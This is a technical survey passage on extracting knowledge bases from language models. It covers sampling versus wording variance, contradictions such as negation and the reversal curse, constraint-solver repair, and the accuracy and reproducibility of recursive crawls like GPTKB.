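Even then, the error does not show that the model lacks the right fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy on questions where the model had the necessary knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43 per cent of errors on such questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The right answer may therefore never appear in the samples, even if the model holds it.

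The prompt can also make an answer stable. In the earlier example of the unknown clerk, "London" was the most likely answer only because the prompt favoured it. More samples would confirm that London is the most likely answer to that prompt, and a lower temperature would make it look even more certain. To find out whether the clerk's name affects the answer, the builder has to change the prompt.

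### Telling sampling from wording

Suppose a builder asks for Curie's birthplace in three wordings, many times each, and gets Warsaw in 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the samples and Paris in the rest. If p is the share of Warsaw answers for a wording, the total variance of the answers (with Warsaw counted as 1 and Paris as 0) splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of p between wordings + average of p(1 − p) within wordings

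Here 0.24 = 0.06 + 0.18, so wording accounts for a quarter of the variance and sampling for the rest. At temperature zero, the first two wordings would always give Warsaw and the third would always give Paris, so the total variance would be 0.22, all of it between wordings. The model's probabilities have not changed, but greedy decoding has turned a partial difference between the wordings into a complete one.

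Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding to keep sampling noise out of their paraphrase results. Their mismatch rates correctly describe an extractor that also uses greedy decoding, but can't be compared with the variation from sampling at temperature 1 to decide whether paraphrasing or sampling matters more. Some of the mismatches may also come from batching, although the Feynman test suggests that this effect is small for short answers.

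The opposite mistake is to sample once per wording and attribute every difference to the wording. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides the variance of test results among questions, prompts and runs, treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of sampling and wording separately on the same survey questions, using ten random seeds with one fixed wording and then 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. That keeps sampling noise out of the prompt figure, but greedy decoding can also exaggerate the differences between prompts, as in the Curie example.

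*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports the effects of both prompts and sampling in one experiment. For the originality of the output, prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variance, the choice of model for 41 per cent and sampling for 11 per cent. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, the shares were 4, 51 and 34 per cent. Because the shares depend so much on what is measured, they are of little use for predicting how answers about birthplaces would vary. A builder would have to repeat the experiment with factual questions, using several samples of each wording at the temperature planned for the extraction.

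Drawing more samples at fixed settings, such as temperature 1, gives a more precise estimate for those settings but does not remove their influence on the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over prompts and repeated runs reduces the variance they cause, but reducing the effects of temperature, model and scoring method requires averaging over different choices of each.

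### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out a stretch of working before it answers, and that text varies from run to run too. The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts about an Italian composer end with Rome and half with Florence, and the model gives each text's conclusion a probability of 99 per cent. A builder who reads the probability of the final answer after a single run will think the model is almost certain. The builder can discover that the answers are evenly split only by sampling the reasoning again from the beginning.

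Reasoning also gives small numerical differences more chances to change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent with the 16-bit format BF16 and close to zero with 32-bit numbers. In reasoning models, the two most likely next words often had nearly equal probabilities, so small numerical differences could change which one was chosen. Output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

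AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 per cent is fewer than three of them. A long calculation also leaves more room for error than a question about a birthplace.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports three runs of GPT-5, a reasoning model, on the same programming task. The success rate was close to 96 per cent each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the 43 requirements.

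## Contradictions among the extracted beliefs

The experiments on wording and sampling compare answers to the same question. A knowledge base also contains answers to different questions that are logically connected, such as who Marie Curie's husband was and who Pierre Curie's wife was. A model can give the same answer to each question every time and still contradict itself between the two.

Extracted triples can fail to fit together because one is missing or because they contradict each other. Suppose a knowledge base contains (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) but no spouse for Pierre. It is missing a triple, but the triples it does contain can all be true. If it instead lists another woman as Pierre's only wife, at least one triple must be false. A program can detect this contradiction without an answer key, although it can't determine which triple is false. It also needs a rule that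 marriage works both ways, and the builder usually has to supply such rules.

### Negation

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's templates to test whether models would affirm both a statement and its negation. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at a slightly higher probability in the negated version. On relations where many subjects share one object, its first answer stayed the same for 45.0 per cent of facts. For birthplaces it stayed the same for only 20.1 per cent, but the ranking of the candidates changed little, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two versions. For most relations, replacing the subject (Einstein with Newton, for example) changed the ranking more than negating the sentence did.

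BERT had to fill the blank with something, and almost any city truthfully completes "Einstein was not born in ___". Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT handled such sentences badly because people seldom write them. They also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It got about 90 per cent of its training sentences right, but only 20 per cent of those held back. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified every unseen sentence correctly, so BERT could learn negation, though it had not done so by filling blanks.

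Chat models can contradict themselves more plainly, because they can answer yes or no. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. With open questions, a judge has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna, whose verdicts on repeated answers matched people's in 98 per cent of cases. That figure measures the judge's reliability, not how often models repeat themselves.

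Triples rarely contain the word "not", but many imply a negation. A basketball game has one final score, so accepting one score means rejecting the others. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a changed answer to each. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check a proposed cure, they tended to confirm the old one as well as the new one. The training text didn't include any statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

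Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in commercial models. When asked which song held a given place in the American charts in a given week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would accept both scores in 10 per cent of disputes. They appear to have multiplied the rates at which it accepted right and wrong scores (80 and 12 per cent), which assumes that the verdicts are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be between zero and 12 per cent.

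### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them correctly 79 per cent of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 resulting pairs and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 per cent, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, although it had named her as his mother.

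GPT-4 might have been declining to discuss private individuals, so the researchers also tested Llama models that had no chat training, and found the same imbalance. For more direct evidence, they trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the description before the name. GPT-3 then supplied the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. When it had learned facts with the name first, giving it the description made the right name no more probable than a random one.

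Models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving facts learned in training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training on forward facts fills one block of a table of weights, but the block needed to answer the reverse question stays at zero.

Some training methods remove the problem by hiding parts of a sentence and making the model restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such models had learned in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. On one set of invented celebrities, BERT-large answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions and a masked-training version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the training never required the models to predict the entity that the reversed question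 asks for. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. The researchers conclude that the models store the two as separate entries. A more complicated link could have escaped their classifier, but the result fits the models' behaviour, since they seem to have to learn "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" separately.

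The gap between direct and reversed questions is smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could complete in something close to their original context. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74 per cent when it ran the other way. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap fell from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models.

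Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them. The multiple-choice result doesn't establish this, because the options turn a reversed question back into a forward one. A model that has learned only that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can pick her son from the four candidates by checking whose mother has that name.

*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) looks for a parent's child by reversing the question. For each candidate child, it scores how probable the parent's name is as the answer. The alternative is to score the children's names after the parent's and subtract each name's general probability, much like the correction for prompt bias. Models trained on labels from the first method scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher on the questions than those trained on labels from the second. The first method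 could also fill gaps in a knowledge base, provided that the right child is among the candidates.

Most failures to reverse a fact are omissions. Even a wrong name need not be a contradiction. If a model names someone other than Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, that is consistent with her being Cruise's mother, because she could have had another son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, every beagle is a dog, but a model that rejects the claim that every dog is a beagle is correct.

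### The symmetry test in GPTKB v1.5

Marriage and siblinghood avoid this difficulty because the relation is the same in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues checked how often GPTKB v1.5, the knowledge base extracted from GPT-4.1, records such relations in both directions. Among its 20 most frequent symmetric relations, "sibling" was the most complete, with 23 per cent of triples present in both directions, compared with 16 per cent for "spouse".

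These gaps could come from the extractor, which prompts for a list of facts about each subject and stores whatever the model includes. A list about a physicist may leave out her husband. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples whose counterpart was missing and asked GPT-4.1 to supply it. The model gave the right name 9 per cent of the time and no name 13 per cent. The researchers class the remaining 78 per cent as hallucinations. Asking again would therefore have filled few of the gaps, and storing the replies would have turned many omissions into contradictions.

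The symmetry test required GPT-4.1 to recall a name, so it supports a narrower claim than Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. A model could accept that marriage is symmetric and still fail to recall an obscure woman's husband, as one would expect from the reversal experiments. The 100 cases were also ones where the first extraction had failed. Since about a fifth of the sampled triples in GPTKB v1.5 were rated false in the researchers' accuracy check, the original triple may sometimes have been wrong.

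A program can fill the gaps without asking the model, by adding (B, spouse, A) wherever it finds (A, spouse, B). This completes the relation but also copies every false marriage. The same rule would do more damage to "founder". The builders' merging step combined "founder" and "founder of", so the relation looks symmetric in places, and the rule would list companies as founders of the people who founded them.

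Other apparent inconsistencies need careful interpretation. In more than 4,000 family triples, one relative is a fictional character and the other a real person. Eliza Hamilton, for instance, appears first as a character in the musical *Hamilton* and later as the historical woman. The "children" relation contains both names and numbers, which Ghosh and colleagues regard as a sign that the model is inconsistent. However, the two kinds of answer may be compatible, since a person can have three children, one of them a daughter called Irène.

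### Rejecting its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) calls the model a generator when it answers a question and a validator when it judges an answer, and measures how often the two agree. A validator that always said "correct" would agree with every answer, so for factual questions the model first writes one correct and one misleading answer, then is shown both in random order and asked which is correct.

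On factual questions, GPT-4 chose the answer it had earlier given as correct 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure usually quoted for GPT-4, 76 per cent, is an average over five tasks. It greatly overstates the inconsistency on factual questions because it includes lower scores on arithmetic puzzles (62.0 per cent) and a task about conflicting instructions (52.0 per cent). As with paraphrase consistency, a model can score highly and still give false answers.

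Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca, a 30-billion-parameter model, only on cases where its answer and its verdict agreed. Its average consistency rose from 60 to 93 per cent, and its answers and verdicts both became more accurate.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter test that covers every candidate answer instead of only the one the model prefers. For each candidate they computed two scores:

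generator score = log(p(answer) ÷ (1 − p(answer)))

validator score = log(p(yes) ÷ p(no))

For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 on statements such as "a poodle is a mammal". Among the true statements alone it was 0.55, so separating true statements from false ones accounted for much of the overall agreement. On synonyms, the correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.33 among the true statements.

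Their method trains the validator to rank statements in the same order as the generator. On synonyms, it raised the overall correlation between the two to 0.77, but the generator's accuracy at telling right from wrong candidates fell from 77.7 to 51.1 per cent. Elazar and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they trained BERT for consistency alone.

It is also unclear how closely the two scores should agree. "A poodle is a kind of" has several correct endings, including "dog", "mammal" and "pet". A validator can give each of them nearly 100 per cent, but a generator has to divide 100 per cent among them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines the two as consistent if the validator accepts exactly the answers the model believes, and the generator gives some probability to each of those answers and none to any other. The sizes of the probabilities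 don't matter under this definition, so Gemma's low probability for "mammal" is not a conflict. Its answers about olives do conflict, because "fruit" was its most probable ending for "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

The opposite failure, accepting an answer that the model could not produce, is only an omission, but it is common. On the same basketball games, GPT 5.4 accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time but produced it only about half the time. In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability to recognise it. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. A builder who asks the model to check its own triples is therefore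 using a check that is biased towards acceptance.

### Implication and incoherent probabilities

Statements that seem unrelated can also contradict each other once an intermediate step connects them. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model has learned that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming, and it combines these into the belief that swallows are fish. It then concludes that swallows have gills. This model is consistent, because its false conclusion follows from a false premise. It would contradict itself if it affirmed that fish have gills and that swallows are fish but denied that swallows have gills.

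Models give probabilities as well as verdicts, and probability theory restricts which ones can go together:

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

p(A) ≤ p(B), if A implies B

p(C) ≥ p(A) + p(B) − 1, if A and B together imply C

A model's probabilities are called incoherent if they break the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95 per cent to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and 98 per cent to "Warsaw is in Poland". If these statements together imply that she was born in Poland, the model should give that at least 93 per cent. If it gives 35 per cent, its probabilities are incoherent.

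Coherent probabilities can still produce a contradictory knowledge base. If two statements each have a probability of 70 per cent, the third rule allows a conclusion that follows from them together to have a probability as low as 40 per cent. A builder who accepts everything above 50 per cent would then store both premises and the denial of the conclusion. Sampling can also produce contradictions. A model that gives one basketball score 80 per cent and another 12 per cent is coherent, but if the builder draws a separate yes or no for each, both will come out as "yes" about 10 per cent of the time. Both contradictions come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers, and a knowledge base that stored the probabilities would not contain them.

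### Repair by constraint solving

A builder can also remove contradictions after the extraction. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's yes-or-no answers in a separate memory and leaves the model unchanged. As *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes it, people write the rules by hand, and a program called a weighted MaxSAT solver reverses ("flips") answers that clash with the others. MaxSAT is short for "maximum satisfiability". The solver looks for the set of verdicts with the lowest total cost:

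cost = sum of the weights of flipped answers + sum of the weights of broken rules

In the Curie example, the model labels "Curie was born in Warsaw" true with 95 per cent confidence, "Warsaw is in Poland" true with 98 per cent confidence, and "Curie was born in Poland" false with 65 per cent confidence. The only rule is that a person born in a city was born in the country that contains it. A common weight is the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the confidence in the verdict.

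| Change | Cost | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Deny that Curie was born in Warsaw | 2.94 | Yes |
| Deny that Warsaw is in Poland | 3.89 | Yes |
| Affirm that Curie was born in Poland | 0.62 | Yes |

Any two flips have a total weight of at least 3.56, so the repair with the lowest total weight is to affirm that Curie was born in Poland. If the weights are log-odds and one treats the three confidences as independent, this is also the most probable combination of answers that obeys the rule. When the rule also has a weight, the solver may break it instead of changing an answer. At a rule weight of 0.5, it would leave all three answers unchanged.

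The solver resolves contradictions in favour of the answers in which the model has more confidence, even if they are false. If the model had assigned 95 per cent confidence to swallows being fish and only 60 per cent to their having no gills, the solver would have changed the second answer and concluded that swallows have gills.

BeliefBank also puts relevant stored beliefs into the prompt when it asks further questions. This uses models' ability to reason from sentences in the prompt, but it makes later answers depend on which beliefs the builder includes. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) replaces the handwritten rules with a separate model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. The language model proposes several answers to each question, and the separate model finds the pairs that conflict. REFLEX (Kassner et al., 2023) has the language model generate the supporting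 statements and the links between them, then applies a solver to the resulting network.

### Is the repaired set still the model's?

One can argue that it is. The confidences come from the model, and the solver changes as little as they allow. In REFLEX, even the rules come largely from the model. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact in the prompt, which suggests that they can often follow a rule when the relevant sentences are together. On this view, the solver only brings together answers that the model gave separately.

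The outcome still depends on the builder's choice of rules and weights. Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Curie was born there in 1867. The model's denial that she was born in Poland may have reflected this, in which case the repair removed a defensible answer because the rule ignored dates. The weights matter when, for example, the solver has to flip either one verdict held with 90 per cent confidence or two held with 60 per cent each. If the weight is the confidence itself, the solver flips the single verdict, which has the lower total weight (0.9 against 1.2). If the weight is the log-odds, it flips the pair (0.81 against 2.20). The confidences also depend on the prompt, so a wording that encourages "yes" gives affirmations more weight and makes the solver less likely to flip them.

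The second argument seems stronger if the aim is to record the model's beliefs. The model still outputs "no" when prompted with the question of whether Curie was born in Poland, so the repaired triple is the builder's inference from the model's other answers, not an extracted belief. A reference work may need exactly that inference, but anyone studying the model also needs the original answer, its confidence and the rule used to overturn it.

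Niwa and colleagues avoid this mismatch by changing the model. They have it complete "The concise fact to solve the problem is that ___", followed by the answer it gave, and treat what it fills in as the belief behind the answer. They then train the model to make the beliefs behind wrong answers less probable and those behind right answers more probable. This raised accuracy on unseen questions by up to 9.6 percentage points in models with about 7 billion parameters. The beliefs may be explanations that the model made up to fit the answer in the prompt, and the training requires knowing which answers are right. A knowledge base extracted afterwards would describe the altered model, as with UniArk's added layers.

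## Building a whole knowledge base by repeated questioning

With a fixed list of questions, an unstable answer affects one entry. In recursive extraction, the names in the model's answers become the subjects of new questions, so an unstable answer can also change which questions come next. One missing triple can keep a whole group of entities out of the knowledge base.

### How a crawl works

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB with a procedure that resembles the way search engines crawl the web by following links:

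1. The builder picks a seed entity. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who wrote about linking documents together in 1945.
2. A prompt asks the model for all the facts it knows about that entity, as triples.
3. A second prompt asks the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as MIT, and which are literals, such as dates.
4. Each named entity that the crawl has not met before joins a queue, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for it. The program finishes all the entities one link from the seed, which form a layer, before it starts on those two links away.
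5. The crawl stops when the queue is empty or when it reaches the builder's limit, here ten layers.
6. A program merges duplicate relations, classes and entities.

From Bush, the crawl reached MIT in one link, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

The GPT-3 procedure by Cohen and colleagues, called LMCRAWL, follows a similar loop but asks about each relation separately and in several wordings. Ghosh and colleagues put its output at about 70 triples per seed after two links. Such a thorough procedure is too slow for millions of entities, so Hu and colleagues dropped the separate request for relations and asked for everything about an entity in one prompt. They also gave up LMCRAWL's rule that two wordings must agree. The main safeguard left in the prompt is an instruction to return an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject. GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for about half of the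 5.8 million entities in the queue.

Two versions of GPTKB came out of this procedure in 2024 and 2025.

| | GPTKB 1.1 | GPTKB 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Average triples per entity | 35 | 16.3 |
| Relations before and after merging | 788,000 / 567,000 | 936,000 / 381,000 |
| Classes before and after merging | 103,000 / 4,715 | 220,000 / 32,000 |
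| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Cost of using the model | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| Triples judged true, per cent | 31 | 75.5 |
| Triples judged plausible, per cent | 61 | 5.0 |
| Triples judged implausible or false, per cent | 8 | 19.5 |

Hu and colleagues calculate that version 1.1 of the knowledge base cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, compared with 1 to 15 cents for earlier automatic projects and $2 to $6 for manual ones.

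### How accurate the triples are

The accuracy figures come from samples because 100 million triples are too many to check. For each of 1,000 sampled triples, a program searched the web for the subject and object and gave the top five snippets to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which judged whether they supported the triple.

Version 1.1 has an accuracy of 92 per cent if plausible triples count as correct, and 31 per cent if they do not. In *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues later took the pessimistic view, estimating that more than 60 per cent of version 1.1's triples were hallucinations. Some entities had over 100,000 triples each, nearly all of them invented.

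The stronger model probably accounts for much of the improvement in version 1.5. Hu and colleagues compared models on about 20,000 entities each and found that web snippets supported 38 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69 per cent of Llama's and 78 per cent of GPT-4o's. They also checked 100 of version 1.5's triples by hand and found 75 correct and 14 wrong. They could not judge the other 11, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense.

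Ghosh and colleagues sampled version 1.5 layer by layer. The share of entities that appear in Wikidata fell as the crawl moved away from Vannevar Bush, but the share of true triples stayed roughly constant, averaging 75 per cent. This suggests that GPT-4.1 did not invent more when entities were obscure. They also contrast the 75 per cent with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 per cent on MMLU and conclude that common benchmarks overstate its factual accuracy. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple choice, whereas in a crawl the model has to produce the facts itself, often about little-known people.

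Some of the breakdown by subject also seems to rest on few triples. On politics, the audit found 72.7 per cent of triples true, 27.3 per cent false and none merely plausible, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest may reflect how polarised political discourse is. A sample of 11 triples, eight true and three false, would give the same percentages. Unless the sample was much larger than that, the absence of merely plausible triples needs no explanation.

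Ghosh and colleagues' manual review of 50 triples that they could not verify is more useful. In 32 of them the object was wrong, usually a related entity. For example, William McKinley appears as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when by their account he served the 17th. Another nine had subjects that were ambiguous, obscure or non-existent. The last nine had relations that made little sense, such as "method" linking a television series to its identification number in a film database. They think the merging step probably caused these nine. If so, nearly a fifth of the failures in this small sample come from the extractor, not GPT-4.1.

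### Settings that show in the output

According to the prompt for triples, very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. In version 1.1, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. Both numbers appear in the prompt, and Hu and colleagues report that most other entities have counts near one of them. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to hold exactly ten facts about so many different subjects, so the size of an entry seems to be a poor guide to how much the model has retained about its subject.

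The number of triples returned also varies between runs. When Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 runs returned about 21 triples and 32 returned about 38. The 52 shorter answers drew on only 79 different triples, each of which appeared in 14 runs on average. The published entry for Bush has 41 triples, but another run might have produced half as many.

Every entity must also have at least one "instanceOf" triple, which gives its class, such as person or film. Version 1.5 has 6.6 million of these, about one triple in 15, and "instanceOf" is by far the most common relation. It is so common because the builders required it, although the model chose the classes. The model chose "person" for 1.06 million entities and "human" for another 139,000, and the merging step did not combine the two, so a count of people has to include both.

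Merging relations is harder than it sounds. The program goes through the relations from the most to the least frequent and compares each with all the more frequent ones. It measures how similar two names are by comparing their embeddings, and merges the rarer relation r into its closest match if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

threshold(r) = 1.4 × log(frequency of r) ÷ log(frequency of the most common relation)

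The program raises results below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers those above 0.95 to 0.95. In version 1.1, the most common relation occurs about 3.1 million times. For a relation that occurs 1,000 times, the formula gives 0.65, so the threshold is 0.75. The threshold is 0.86 for a relation that occurs 10,000 times and 0.95 for one that occurs 100,000 times. Rare relations therefore merge most easily, which removes a lot of clutter but makes mistakes about them more likely.

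Relations with similar names can have different meanings. Version 1.5 merged "founder of" with "founder", which can turn (Bill Gates, founder of, Microsoft) into (Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft), meaning that Microsoft founded Bill Gates. GPT-4.1 may never have generated that claim. Ghosh and colleagues found the same kind of error with "author" and "abbreviation".

Other duplicates survived because version 1.1 merged entities only if they were people with the same date of birth, very similar names and at least 30 per cent of their triples in common. The Elbe, for example, has five entries, including "River Elbe" and "Elbe River". Three of them give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. A better rule would have merged these entries, and the builder would then have had to choose one length or keep both and leave a visible contradiction.

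### Whether a crawl comes to an end

The builders of GPTKB stopped both versions themselves, so it is unclear whether the model had run out of facts. Giordano and Razniewski tested this on topics small enough to exhaust: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They used GPTKB's prompts and added only an instruction to return nothing about subjects outside the topic. The experiments took place in June and July 2025 and cost about $80 in OpenAI fees.

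All ten runs on each topic finished with GPT-4.1-mini, English prompts and a temperature of zero. A Babylon run took about three hours and produced an average of 1,670 entities and 11,671 triples, with the last ones about 20 layers from the seed. The comedy yielded 163 entities and the stock index 274. All the runs that started from other Babylonian seeds or used a temperature of 1 also finished.

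Changing the language or the model could keep a crawl from finishing. Of ten runs in different languages, those in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped them. The model kept adding qualifiers to names it had already produced, such as extending "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Giordano and Razniewski also ran five other models twice each. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken, a small European model, did not finish in 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples on ancient Babylon, including invented Wikidata identifiers and facts about Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947. Teuken returned malformed output, including a king's name in which the syllable "mu" was repeated over and over.

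Whether a crawl ends depends on how many new names each question brings in. Suppose every question adds m entities, on average, that the crawl has not met before. Starting from one seed, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m), if m is less than 1

This limit is 10 entities for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99, and there is no limit for m = 1 or more. In a real crawl, m starts high and falls as names begin to repeat. If a model keeps inventing variants of old names, m stays high even if the model knows very little. The size of an unfinished crawl is therefore not a measure of knowledge. If it were, Llama 4 Scout would score more than 200 times higher than GPT-4.1-mini on Babylon.

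Giordano and Razniewski suggest a way to justify cutting off a general crawl. If a topic takes about 20 layers to exhaust, then a crawl that stops at layer n should have completed every topic it reached by layer n − 20. GPTKB stopped at layer 10, so this rule gives no assurance that it completed any topic.

### What a second run reproduces

Giordano and Razniewski compared pairs of runs using two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of entities found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The second measure is the share of entities with a semantic match, meaning that the other run contains a name whose embedding has a similarity of at least 0.95. Suppose one run found Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another found Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. They share one exact name out of four, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25. If the two temple names count as a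 semantic match, two of the first run's three entities and both of the second run's have a match, an average of 83 per cent.

The table gives the results for Babylonian entities. Each row compares the runs within one experiment, and the last column is the standard deviation of the number of entities divided by its mean.

| What differed between the runs | Jaccard similarity | Semantic matches, per cent | Variation in number of entities |
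|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3 | 0.12 |
| Seed | 0.33 | 57.9 | 0.10 |
| Temperature of 1 in every run | 0.32 | 57.2 | 0.08 |
| Model (those that finished) | 0.27 | 49.7 | 0.43 |
| Language (after translation into English) | 0.06 | 28.1 | 0.90 |

Reruns on the comedy had a Jaccard similarity of 0.41 and 61.3 per cent semantic matches, while those on the stock index had 0.51 and 69.0 per cent. These narrower topics limit how far the model's output can drift.

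Giordano and Razniewski conclude that extraction is highly robust to the choice of seed and temperature. "Robust" here means that results differ no more when a setting is changed than when the same run is repeated. Two builders who started from different Babylonian kings would end up with knowledge bases about as similar as two runs from the same king, which are not very similar. They tested the seeds on finished crawls, which should cover the same connected region wherever they start. If a crawl stops after ten layers, the seed may still affect which obscure entities it reaches.

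Runs at a temperature of 1 agree with one another about as much as runs at zero do, but this result doesn't show how well the two sets agree with each other. The more striking finding is that a temperature of zero brought no gain in repeatability here. Even at that setting, tiny numerical differences on the server can change a word, and this can happen at thousands of points in a crawl.

The two measures look further apart than they are. If two runs of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of J, the share of each run's entities that also appear in the other is

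share in common = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

For J = 0.33, the overlap between the runs is 50 per cent, not the third that Giordano and Razniewski give. Counting near-identical names as matches raises it only to 58 per cent. The same change raises the overlap from 58 to 61 per cent for the comedy and from 68 to 69 per cent for the stock index. Their summary, that the knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, therefore seems too generous. Different spelling explains a small part of the disagreement, and most of the remaining entities have no close counterpart in the other run.

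By exact match, 1,060 entities in the first Babylon run were absent from the second, and only 152 of them had a semantic match there. Of 20 missing entities traced by hand, five were present under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and two were present but the model had classed them as literals. Ten were missing because the crawl never reached the entity that led to them, and three because the triple linking to them was missing.

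Recursion lets variation between runs cascade along a chain of links. If each link recurs in 90 per cent of reruns, an entity at the end of a single chain of five links will recur 59 per cent of the time, and one at the end of ten links only 35 per cent. A second, independent chain of ten links would raise that 35 per cent to 58. A well-known king mentioned in hundreds of triples has many such chains, while a minor official may have only one.

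That would help explain why popular entities are more stable. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. Semantic matches rose from 48.7 per cent for Babylonian entities that are not in Wikidata to 72.3 per cent for the most popular quarter. On the stock index, they rose from 50 per cent to 81 per cent for the second most popular quarter, then dipped to 78 per cent for the most popular. The model probably also has firmer information about well-known entities, so more chains may not be the only reason.

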